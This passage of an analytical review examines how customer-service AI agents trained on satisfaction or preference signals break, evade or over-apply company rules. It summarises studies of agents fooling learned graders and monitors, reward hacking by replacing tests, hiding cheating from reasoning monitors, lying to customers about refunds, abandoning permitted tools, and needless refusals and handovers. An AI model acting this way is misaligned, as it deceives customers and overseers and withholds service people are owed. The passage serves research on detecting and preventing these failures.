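Preference training did not reduce violations unless the rejected attempts contained some. When Yu used any failed attempt as the rejected one, about 55% of the rejected attempts contained a violation, and the result fell between those of the other two versions. The number of pairs doesn't explain the difference. The version without violations had only 73 pairs, but when Yu cut the main version to 73 pairs, its violation rate was just 6.2%.

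Rejecting successful attacks prevented attacks equally well but left twice as many violations, because many forbidden calls never achieve the attacker's goal. Similarly, a support desk that trained only on conversations in which it lost money would miss skipped identity checks that happened to do no harm.

Some of the agent's training also carried over to other rules. Yu trained a version on banking and travel alone and tested it on office tasks, which have their own rules. Violations fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent trained on all three sets. Most of the improvement came from tools that the office tasks share with travel. Forbidden emails disappeared, but forbidden file deletions, which are possible only in the office tasks, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. The agent seems to have learned generally to avoid acting on people or things the user hasn't named, which would help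 with some new company rules but not others.

These results come from preference training under prompt injection and did not involve customer satisfaction. The pressure in Yu's tests came from outsiders, while at a support desk it comes from the customer. This matters because several of Yu's rules allow an action if the user asked for it. Such a rule would approve every unauthorized refund that a customer requested. The checker would instead need to test whether the customer is entitled to the refund.

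### Avoiding a tool instead of learning its rule

Part of the improvement came from agents that stopped using certain tools. On travel tasks that require the agent to change something, the success rate fell from 64.3% to 0.0% in the run Yu examined in detail. Both test tasks involved adding a calendar event, and the trained agent no longer added any. In banking, payments the rules allow fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts.

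According to Yu, an agent must see a tool used both correctly and incorrectly to learn when it may use it. The banking data had no example of the payment tool being used within the rules, so an agent that never used it would fit the training pairs perfectly. But the travel data contained 25 permitted calendar events, so compliant examples alone are not enough. When Yu limited how many rejected attempts involved each tool, overall task completion rose to 43.9%, but the agent still solved none of the travel tasks that require a change.

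Yu ran a matched test at 41 points in conversations where the agent could call the same tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. With training, the rate of forbidden calls fell from 56.1% to zero, and the rate of permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5% to 24.4%. The agent had learned to tell permitted from forbidden targets for payments and emails, but it avoided hotel bookings and calendar events altogether.

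At the refund desk, the satisfaction reward would counteract this avoidance, whereas Yu's preference pairs included no comparable reward for using a tool when the rules permit it. But a checker that wrongly blocks permitted refunds could still teach the agent to avoid them, and Yu's checker made this kind of mistake. It looked for words such as "schedule" or "change" to decide whether a user had requested an action. "Add an event" contained none of the listed words, so the checker blocked the agent from creating the event. Of the 71 successful training attempts that it marked as violations, 26 were false alarms in which it had blocked the action the user wanted.

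Yu recommends running the checker on the untrained agent's successful attempts before training, to check that it never refuses an action the task requires. This test would have caught these errors, but the training used the rules unchanged.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the same kind of preference training led the agent to stop changing any data in all 60 test conversations, and its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%. Successful attempts on these tasks already follow the rules 95 to 99% of the time, because success requires a correct final database. The rejected attempts therefore mostly contained the same kinds of changes that the tasks require, and the agent learned to avoid making any changes. Li and Shi's airline agent had also learned not to act.

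### Keeping the checker after training

A company can also leave the checker running once the agent is in use, to block forbidden tool calls before they take effect. With the untrained agent, Yu's checker kept every attack from succeeding, but it intervened in 39.2% of attempts, and task completion fell from 35.5% to 32.2%. After training, it intervened in 8.8% of attempts, and the agent completed 36.0% of tasks with no successful attacks. Training and blocking therefore work well together, since the trained agent needs blocking less often and the checker stops most of the remaining violations.

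For a support desk, this is the most direct protection against unauthorized refunds, because correct code blocks a forbidden payment however hard the customer pushes. The company could also run the checker during satisfaction training. If the tool blocks the payment, the agent doesn't get the 0.9 for an unauthorized refund, so training shouldn't reinforce the attempt. The checker wouldn't stop the agent from making promises, though. An agent that can't pay an insistent customer may still earn a good rating by saying that the money is on its way, much like the booking assistant that learned to claim a failed booking had succeeded.

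### How agents learn to fool a grader

A learned grader that is accurate before training may become inaccurate during it. Suppose a grader catches 90% of unauthorized refunds and misses the 10% in which the agent falsely says a supervisor approved the refund. With a penalty weight of 2, an unauthorized refund to an insistent customer scores 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 if the grader catches it and 0.9 if the agent makes the false claim. A refusal scores 0.1. Training therefore makes the false claim more common until the grader catches almost no unauthorized refunds. If the grader instead missed 10% of unauthorized refunds at random, each would score −0.9 on average, and the agent would learn to refuse.

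In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests with its own. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a much larger model detected cheating, but in most training runs the smaller model learned to cheat anyway. They then simulated monitors that made random errors. At 90% and even 70% accuracy, the simulated monitors matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

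The model got cheating answers past the judge by adding explanations. When it was trained without a judge, 5% of its cheating answers had a block of explanation after the code, compared with 29% when it was trained with one. The share with printed lists of test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each trait alone was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so the model probably relied on a combination. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy on cheating fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. A different grader may therefore miss the same violations in a trained agent.

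Stronger judges held up better during training, even though all had performed about equally beforehand. Asking them to reason before giving a verdict helped one judge and harmed another. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating, while large ones made fooling the monitor the best way to get reward. With the strongest penalties from a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity), 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

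One of the other tasks resembles customer support more closely. Simulated patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time, and the reward gave partial credit for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. A simple judge penalty reduced this sycophancy only somewhat. With a stronger judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier training questions, sycophancy fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and the medical answers stayed as accurate. A well-designed learned grader can therefore counter a faulty reward, at least with a small model that writes no reasoning.

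Even if an agent never fools its grader, it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards instead of learning to follow the rules. Such an agent behaves identically to one that follows the rules as long as the grader rewards following them. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims about what its grader rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if taught that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so during training the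 model became more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

Nobody has run this test on a support agent trained for satisfaction. If such an agent behaved like the late version of o3, it might follow refund rules in training and break them once it believed that only the customer's rating counted. This could also happen with executable checkers, because an agent can form beliefs about what a program rewards.

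Penalties that reach the reasoning an agent writes before it acts can also make violations harder to notice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run, separate from any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same.

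A support agent's reasoning might state that a customer isn't entitled to a refund but will probably give a better rating if they get one. If a grader penalizes that statement, training could remove it without stopping the refund. Showing the grader only the messages and tool calls avoids penalizing the reasoning directly, but Wong and colleagues cite research suggesting that training on outputs alone can also obscure the reasoning.

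## Rigidity: wrongful refusals, needless handovers and unclear rules

An agent that never makes an unauthorized concession may still serve customers badly. It is rigid if it refuses, delays or hands over cases that the operator rules allow it to settle. Most violation signals don't detect rigidity because they cover the agent's actions but not its omissions. The inaction trap is the extreme case, but an agent can also be rigid with only some customers.

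### Measuring rigidity

Refusals and handovers can each be measured with a simple rate:

wrongful refusal rate = entitled requests refused / all entitled requests

needless handover rate = solvable cases handed over / all solvable cases

A case is solvable if the agent's rules and tools let it reach the right outcome, which may be a refusal. An agent that hands over a customer with no valid claim, instead of refusing the request itself, has therefore made a needless handover, even though it granted the customer nothing.

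*SCOPE* (2026) turns written rules into small programs that combine a model's yes-or-no answers. Its program for handovers checks first whether the conversation warranted one, then whether the agent's last reply made one. The agent passes only if the two answers match, so the check catches missing handovers as well as needless ones. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as a handover but giving the customer a phone number does not, so an agent that sends customers to a phone line needs a separate check.

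Needless questions are harder to count because the rules require some questions, such as asking the customer to confirm before changing an order. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) counts the customer's messages and, separately, those that approve, reject or revise a proposed action. Two of its longer retail cases took 9 and 11 customer messages, with four confirmations each, but these customers had several requests at once, so length alone is a poor measure. It would be fairer to compare the number of questions the agent asks with the fewest the case requires.

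### Why an agent hands customers over

*XYEval* (2026) gives an example from the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed, and the agent correctly refuses. When the customer asks whether the agent is calling them a liar, the agent transfers them to a human, reasoning that further argument would not help. The agent has broken no refund rule, but an employee now has to repeat the refusal.

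A satisfaction reward can teach an agent to make needless handovers. Suppose a handover at the refund desk scores 0.6 with every customer and carries no penalty. Customers entitled to a refund still get one, which scores 0.9. For everyone else, a handover scores more than a refusal, which scores 0.5 with customers who accept it and 0.1 with those who insist. If the violation signal is perfect, any penalty weight above 0.3 makes an unauthorized refund worth less than a handover. The agent then hands over all 40 customers without a claim. Average satisfaction is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.78, compared with 0.70 for an agent that follows the rules and settles every case itself.

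The company can correct this by deducting from the agent's reward for each handover. With a deduction of 0.2, a handover is worth 0.4, which is less than refusing a customer who accepts the refusal but more than refusing one who insists. At any penalty weight above 0.5, the agent then hands over only the 10 insistent customers to employees.

| Handover cost | Penalty weight | Customers handed over | Unauthorized refunds | Average satisfaction |
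|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.3 | 40 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | Above 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

Any handover penalty between 0.1 and 0.5 leads the agent to hand over the same 10 customers, and so does a limit of 10 handovers per 100 customers. A limit may be easier to set, because the company knows how many customers its staff can take. Handovers also reduce the penalty weight the desk needs for breaking rules, because the agent no longer has to choose between an angry customer and a forbidden refund.

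A fixed penalty for every handover also discourages justified ones. The company could use a check like the one in *SCOPE* to penalize only needless handovers, but the check's errors would then affect training.

False alarms can also lead the agent to hand over entitled customers. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it starts doing so at a penalty weight of 10 if each handover reduces the reward by 0.2, and at 6 if handovers don't reduce it. Both weights are well below 14, where the agent would otherwise start refusing these customers.

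### What a handover is worth to the customer

A score of 0.6 for every handover is probably too generous for angry customers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In the experiment, 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the agent couldn't handle the question or the customer became frustrated, and supervising workers could also step in on their own.

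The team matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker had handled from the start. Customers rated the chats from 1 to 5.

| Course of the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Difference in rating | Difference in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software hands over a question beyond the agent | 44.1% | No clear difference | +19.1% |
| Software hands over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | −0.928 | +40.8% |
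| Worker steps in first | 12.3% | −0.524 | +9.5% |
| No handover | 35.0% | −0.858 | −64.6% |

Frustrated customers were also 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same problem. Workers who took over their chats replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think these handovers came too late, after the frustration had built up. Part of the difference is probably due to selection, because the software picked out these customers for being unhappy and they could not be matched with equally unhappy ones.

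A fall of 0.928 on a five-point scale is about 0.23 on the refund desk's scale. Handing over an insistent customer would then score about 0.37, or 0.17 after subtracting 0.2 for the handover. A refusal scores 0.1, so the agent would still hand these customers over. However, average satisfaction would be 0.73, barely above the 0.70 for settling every case.

### Paying the agent to solve the case first

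Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, designed a reward that makes solving a case worth more than handing it over. They trained retail agents whose tools sometimes fail. In some tasks, repeating the call can work, while in others the agent has to switch to another tool. In the remaining tasks, every route is blocked and the agent should hand the case over. The reward is:

completed task: efficiency × repetition factor

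uncompleted task: 0.3 × (required actions taken / all required actions) × repetition factor

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 steps and then falls by 0.02 for each additional step, but never below 0.3. The repetition factor is normally 1 and drops to 0 if the agent makes the same call four or more times. An agent that completes a task in 20 steps without repeating itself earns 0.84. If it hands the task over after half the required actions, it earns 0.15.

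A correct handover earns no bonus, because Chen and colleagues feared that a bonus would teach the agent to stop too early. The agent learns when to stop from instructions it receives during training and from practice on the impossible tasks. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.4% of new tasks with failing tools, up from 20.1%. Its success rate with working tools hardly changed. The final test left out impossible tasks, so it does not show whether the agent hands over the right cases.

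Like τ-bench's score, this reward depends on a known correct outcome. A justified refusal can earn the full reward no matter how angry the customer is, so an agent trained on this reward has much less reason to pass insistent customers to an employee than one trained on satisfaction.

### Obeying prohibitions without finishing the work

Current models fail to complete permitted work more often than they do something forbidden. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested 16 models on 555 business tasks built at the software company Salesforce, using invented records. In 165 of the tasks, the scoring includes a prohibition, such as a tool the agent must not call or a record it must not change. Even an attempted call to a forbidden tool counts as a violation. One attempt per model at each of these tasks gives 2,640 trials:

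| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke no prohibition and met all other requirements | 1,764 | 66.8% |
| Broke no prohibition but failed another requirement | 644 | 24.4% |
| Broke a prohibition | 232 | 8.8% |

The models therefore passed every prohibition check in 91.2% of trials, and 73.5% of their failures involved no prohibited behavior. A violation signal based only on prohibitions would be the same for the 644 incomplete trials as for the successful ones.

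Some of the 644 failures were mistakes rather than rigidity, because an agent also fails if it calls the wrong tool or tells the customer the wrong thing. Success was higher on tasks without prohibitions, at 82.1%, but those were different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of the prohibitions. The 91.2% may also overstate how well the models understand the rules because, as Banerjee and colleagues note, an agent can avoid a forbidden action by failing to act.

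An agent can still succeed after a rule checker blocks a forbidden call. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the checker blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 airline conversations and 131 of 1,368 retail ones. Among the conversations with a blocked call, the agent succeeded in 76.5% of the airline ones and 82.4% of the retail ones. Many blocked calls lacked only a step that the agent could still take, such as getting the customer's confirmation. In other cases, the customer was not entitled to a cancellation, so the right outcome was to refuse it.

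### When a reviewer asks for too much

A model that reviews the agent's calls can reduce violations and still get in the way of permitted work. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, had a second model check GPT-4o's tool calls on τ²-bench before they took effect. If it objected, GPT-4o revised the call. The causes of failure changed as follows:

| Cause | Share of failures without a reviewer | Share with a reviewer |
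|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | 31% | 18% |
| Missed context | 24% | 15% |
| Wrong tool | 19% | 22% |
| Wrong details in a tool call | 16% | 18% |
| Over-verbalization (unnecessary talk) | 10% | 27% |

These percentages are shares of failures, and the number of failures also changed. With the best reviewer, the failure rate fell from 51.3% to 44.2%. If the breakdown in the table comes from that version, rule violations caused failure in about 8% of conversations, down from 16%, but over-verbalization caused failure in about 12%, up from about 5%, which offset most of that gain.

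The extra talk arose because the reviewer objected to replies that contained a tool call without an explanation. On a separate benchmark of single tool calls, the reviewer wrongly rejected valid calls as incomplete, and 23% of cases went through needless rounds of review. An explicit instruction to accept such calls cut that share to 8%.

On τ²-bench, average success fell from 55.8% to 52.9% when Ta and colleagues gave the reviewer more detailed instructions, telling it to pay particular attention to context, preconditions and the benchmark's constraints. The best reviewer raised success on telecom tasks from 41.2% to 64.0%, but airline and retail results fell slightly. The study did not train the agent on the reviewer's objections. If a company did, the agent might learn to add explanations and questions before actions that the rules already permit.

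### Fixing the order of steps

A company can also build its procedure into the software around the model. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, compared two designs on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, telecom and loans. One agent received the whole procedure at the start, while the other received one step at a time. After each tool call, software chose the second agent's next step and gave it only the tools for that step.

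The score is the share of details, such as customer numbers, that the agent enters correctly in its tool calls. It drops to zero if the agent misses a call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order.

| GPT-4o's score | Whole procedure at once | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information and working tools | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks required information | 0.309 | 0.530 |
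| All conversations | 0.564 | 0.717 |

The step-by-step agent did better because it stopped when a required step failed, while the other agent often carried on. Stopping there is not rigidity, since the procedure does not allow the agent to continue. But the scoring favors rigid behavior, because it penalizes one harmless extra lookup as heavily as skipping a loan's risk assessment.

The simulated customers also followed the steps in order, so the test cannot show how the agent treats someone who changes their mind or asks about something else. Balaji and colleagues work at Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design for more than 6,000 calls a day. They tested only older models, and current ones may need less guidance.

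### When the rule itself is unclear

Real company rules leave some cases open. Amazon, for example, accepts returns of unused items but does not define "unused" for every product. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 40 return requests written around such gaps, each paired with 10 customer personalities. The four models all chose the same kind of outcome, such as a full refund or a replacement, in only 4.2% of the 400 combinations. In 13.3%, each model chose a different one.

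Repeated runs of the same model also reached different outcomes. Two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, and two runs of GPT-OSS-120B matched only 28.6% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes the rules allowed. A better model would therefore not solve the problem, because these cases have no single correct answer.

In all four models, agents given a very helpful persona denied requests least often, and those given a direct persona denied them most often. The effect was modest, and some models replaced denials with handovers rather than refunds. Anxious and outgoing customers got slightly better outcomes than others, and agreeable customers got slightly worse ones. Satisfaction training would probably push an agent towards the very helpful persona, because customers with borderline claims rate refunds more highly than denials.

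The violation signal has to assign a number to each borderline refund. Suppose a borderline customer at the refund desk gives the same scores as an entitled one, the penalty weight is 1 and a handover is worth 0.4. If the signal marks every borderline refund as a violation, a refund is worth −0.1, so the agent hands the customer over. If the signal marks none, the agent pays every borderline claim.

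A compromise is to set the signal to p, the share of qualified readers who would call the refund a violation. The refund is then worth 0.9 − p × penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the agent pays if p is below 50% and otherwise hands the customer over. With a weight of 5, it pays only if p is below 10%. A company that raises the weight to stop clear violations therefore also makes the agent much stricter in doubtful cases.

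A violation limit has a similar problem. Ten borderline refunds with p = 30% count as three violations, enough to exceed a limit of 2 in 100 even if the agent makes no clear mistake. Under strict priority, the agent can't give a refund with any p above zero if it can refuse or hand over without a violation.

The company can avoid these problems by deciding what the rule means. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave agents a definite rule for each ambiguity, the agents' score for following the rules rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. The improvement was modest, but a definite rule also provides a standard for the violation signal.

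Sometimes the rule is clear but the evidence is missing. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent is asked to backdate a subscription refund but finds no record that the customer cancelled. The agent looks up everything it should, issues no refund and reports the request as blocked. It scores zero because the correct decision was to defer. The difference between blocking and deferring matters to a customer who did cancel and may still find proof.

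A company can treat such cases as undecided. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for organizing work between people and agents, has the agent give a reason when it abstains, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting rules or lack of authority. The company can then use frequent abstentions to spot a missing tool or an unclear rule. In training, it could exempt undecided cases from both the violation signal and the handover charge. Someone other than the agent would have to confirm that a case is undecided, because otherwise the agent could avoid the charge by calling every difficult case unclear.

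### Misleading customers about what they are owed

An agent can also save the company money by lying to customers about their rights. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on 112 customer-service cases, such as refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. In 64 of them, the customer was owed what they asked for. Each model first read the rule and the customer's record, then answered a neutral question about what the customer was owed. The researchers counted lies only where the model had answered correctly, to avoid mistaking ignorance for deception.

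The agent then received a private business goal that favored denying the claim, but was not told to lie. On average, the models lied in about a quarter of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in just over half. When agents were explicitly instructed to deny the claim and give a false explanation, the average rose to about 69%. In five of the eight kinds of service, the most common way of lying was to invent a company rule.

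Customer ratings would miss many of these lies. Among the 11 models that lied most under the business goal, simulated customers who began with little trust in the agent caught about 72% of lies, while those who began with high trust caught 32%. The simulated customers followed built-in rules for when to check a claim, so real customers may catch more or fewer.

Training gives an agent a motive to lie when it discourages permitted refunds. With a perfect violation signal, the refund desk's agent has no such motive, because paying an entitled customer earns 0.9 and no penalty. But under a cap of 60 refunds per 100 customers, which counts permitted refunds too, the best agent in the earlier example refused 10 entitled customers and averaged 0.71. Suppose those customers would give 0.5 instead of 0.2 if a false explanation persuaded them that they had no claim. Lying to them would then raise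 the average to 0.74 and keep the agent within the cap.

A signal that detects only unauthorized concessions would not catch these lies, because the agent has conceded nothing. The signal would also have to detect false statements about what customers are owed. Satisfaction ratings alone could reward the lie, as they did in this example.

The same study found that fine-tuning on the most honest of several sampled responses reduced lying under the business goal. Training that favored the company's preferred outcomes did not significantly increase lying. Fine-tuning on conversations graded for deception made lies more successful in conversations without the business goal, but did not clearly make them more frequent when the goal was present. These were small experiments on a few open-weight models, so larger-scale training for a company's benefit could still increase lying.

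### A trained sales agent on live websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a commercially trained agent. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2, or to no agent. Some sites also included human staff. Auditors read 2,000 random conversations from each AI agent, along with any that monitoring software or customers had flagged. They found no unauthorized offers by Javo and three by the GPT-5.2 agent.

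This difference is weak evidence that Javo follows the rules better. If both agents made such offers equally often, all three would come from the same agent a quarter of the time. Finding none in 2,000 random conversations is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or nearly 700 improper offers in Javo's 452,000 conversations. The count also measures each agent together with its filter, which checked prices, discounts and statements about the rules before customers saw them. During the trial, an agent was paused on two sites after a check for unauthorized discounts was triggered, but the account of the pauses does not identify the agent.

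Javo was trained to increase sales rather than satisfaction, without reinforcement learning. The developers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on commercial conversations. They then used preference pairs to favor replies that came before progress towards a purchase over those that came before the customer stalled or left. They used a further 34,000 examples to train it not to invent discounts or product claims, to disclose that it was an AI and to hand over when a customer asked for a person.

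Javo did not become noticeably less useful to customers. Its conversations led to a purchase, booking or qualified lead 11.26% of the time, compared with 11.20% for human staff, and satisfaction was almost identical (4.42 and 4.43 out of 5). But customers who want to buy something put less pressure on an agent than customers who demand a refund. The results also do not show how often Javo handed conversations over.

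Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came from his client and agency network. He does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. Some results are also hard to reconcile. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent earned roughly 6% less than no agent. That would be a surprisingly large loss when only 8% of visitors used it.

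A smaller offline comparison gives more information about the effect of training on rules:

| Version | Sales benchmark (0 to 10) | τ-bench retail tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before training | 5.73 | 65.0% |
| Trained without examples of the rules | 7.13 | 58.0% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73.0% |

Sales training without the examples made the model better at selling but worse at retail tasks with written rules. Adding the examples raised success on those tasks by 15 percentage points and lowered the sales score by only 0.12. These are single results from the company's own tests, and the retail score measures more than whether the model follows rules. Still, if the model had learned to follow the rules by refusing or handing over solvable cases, its retail score should have fallen.
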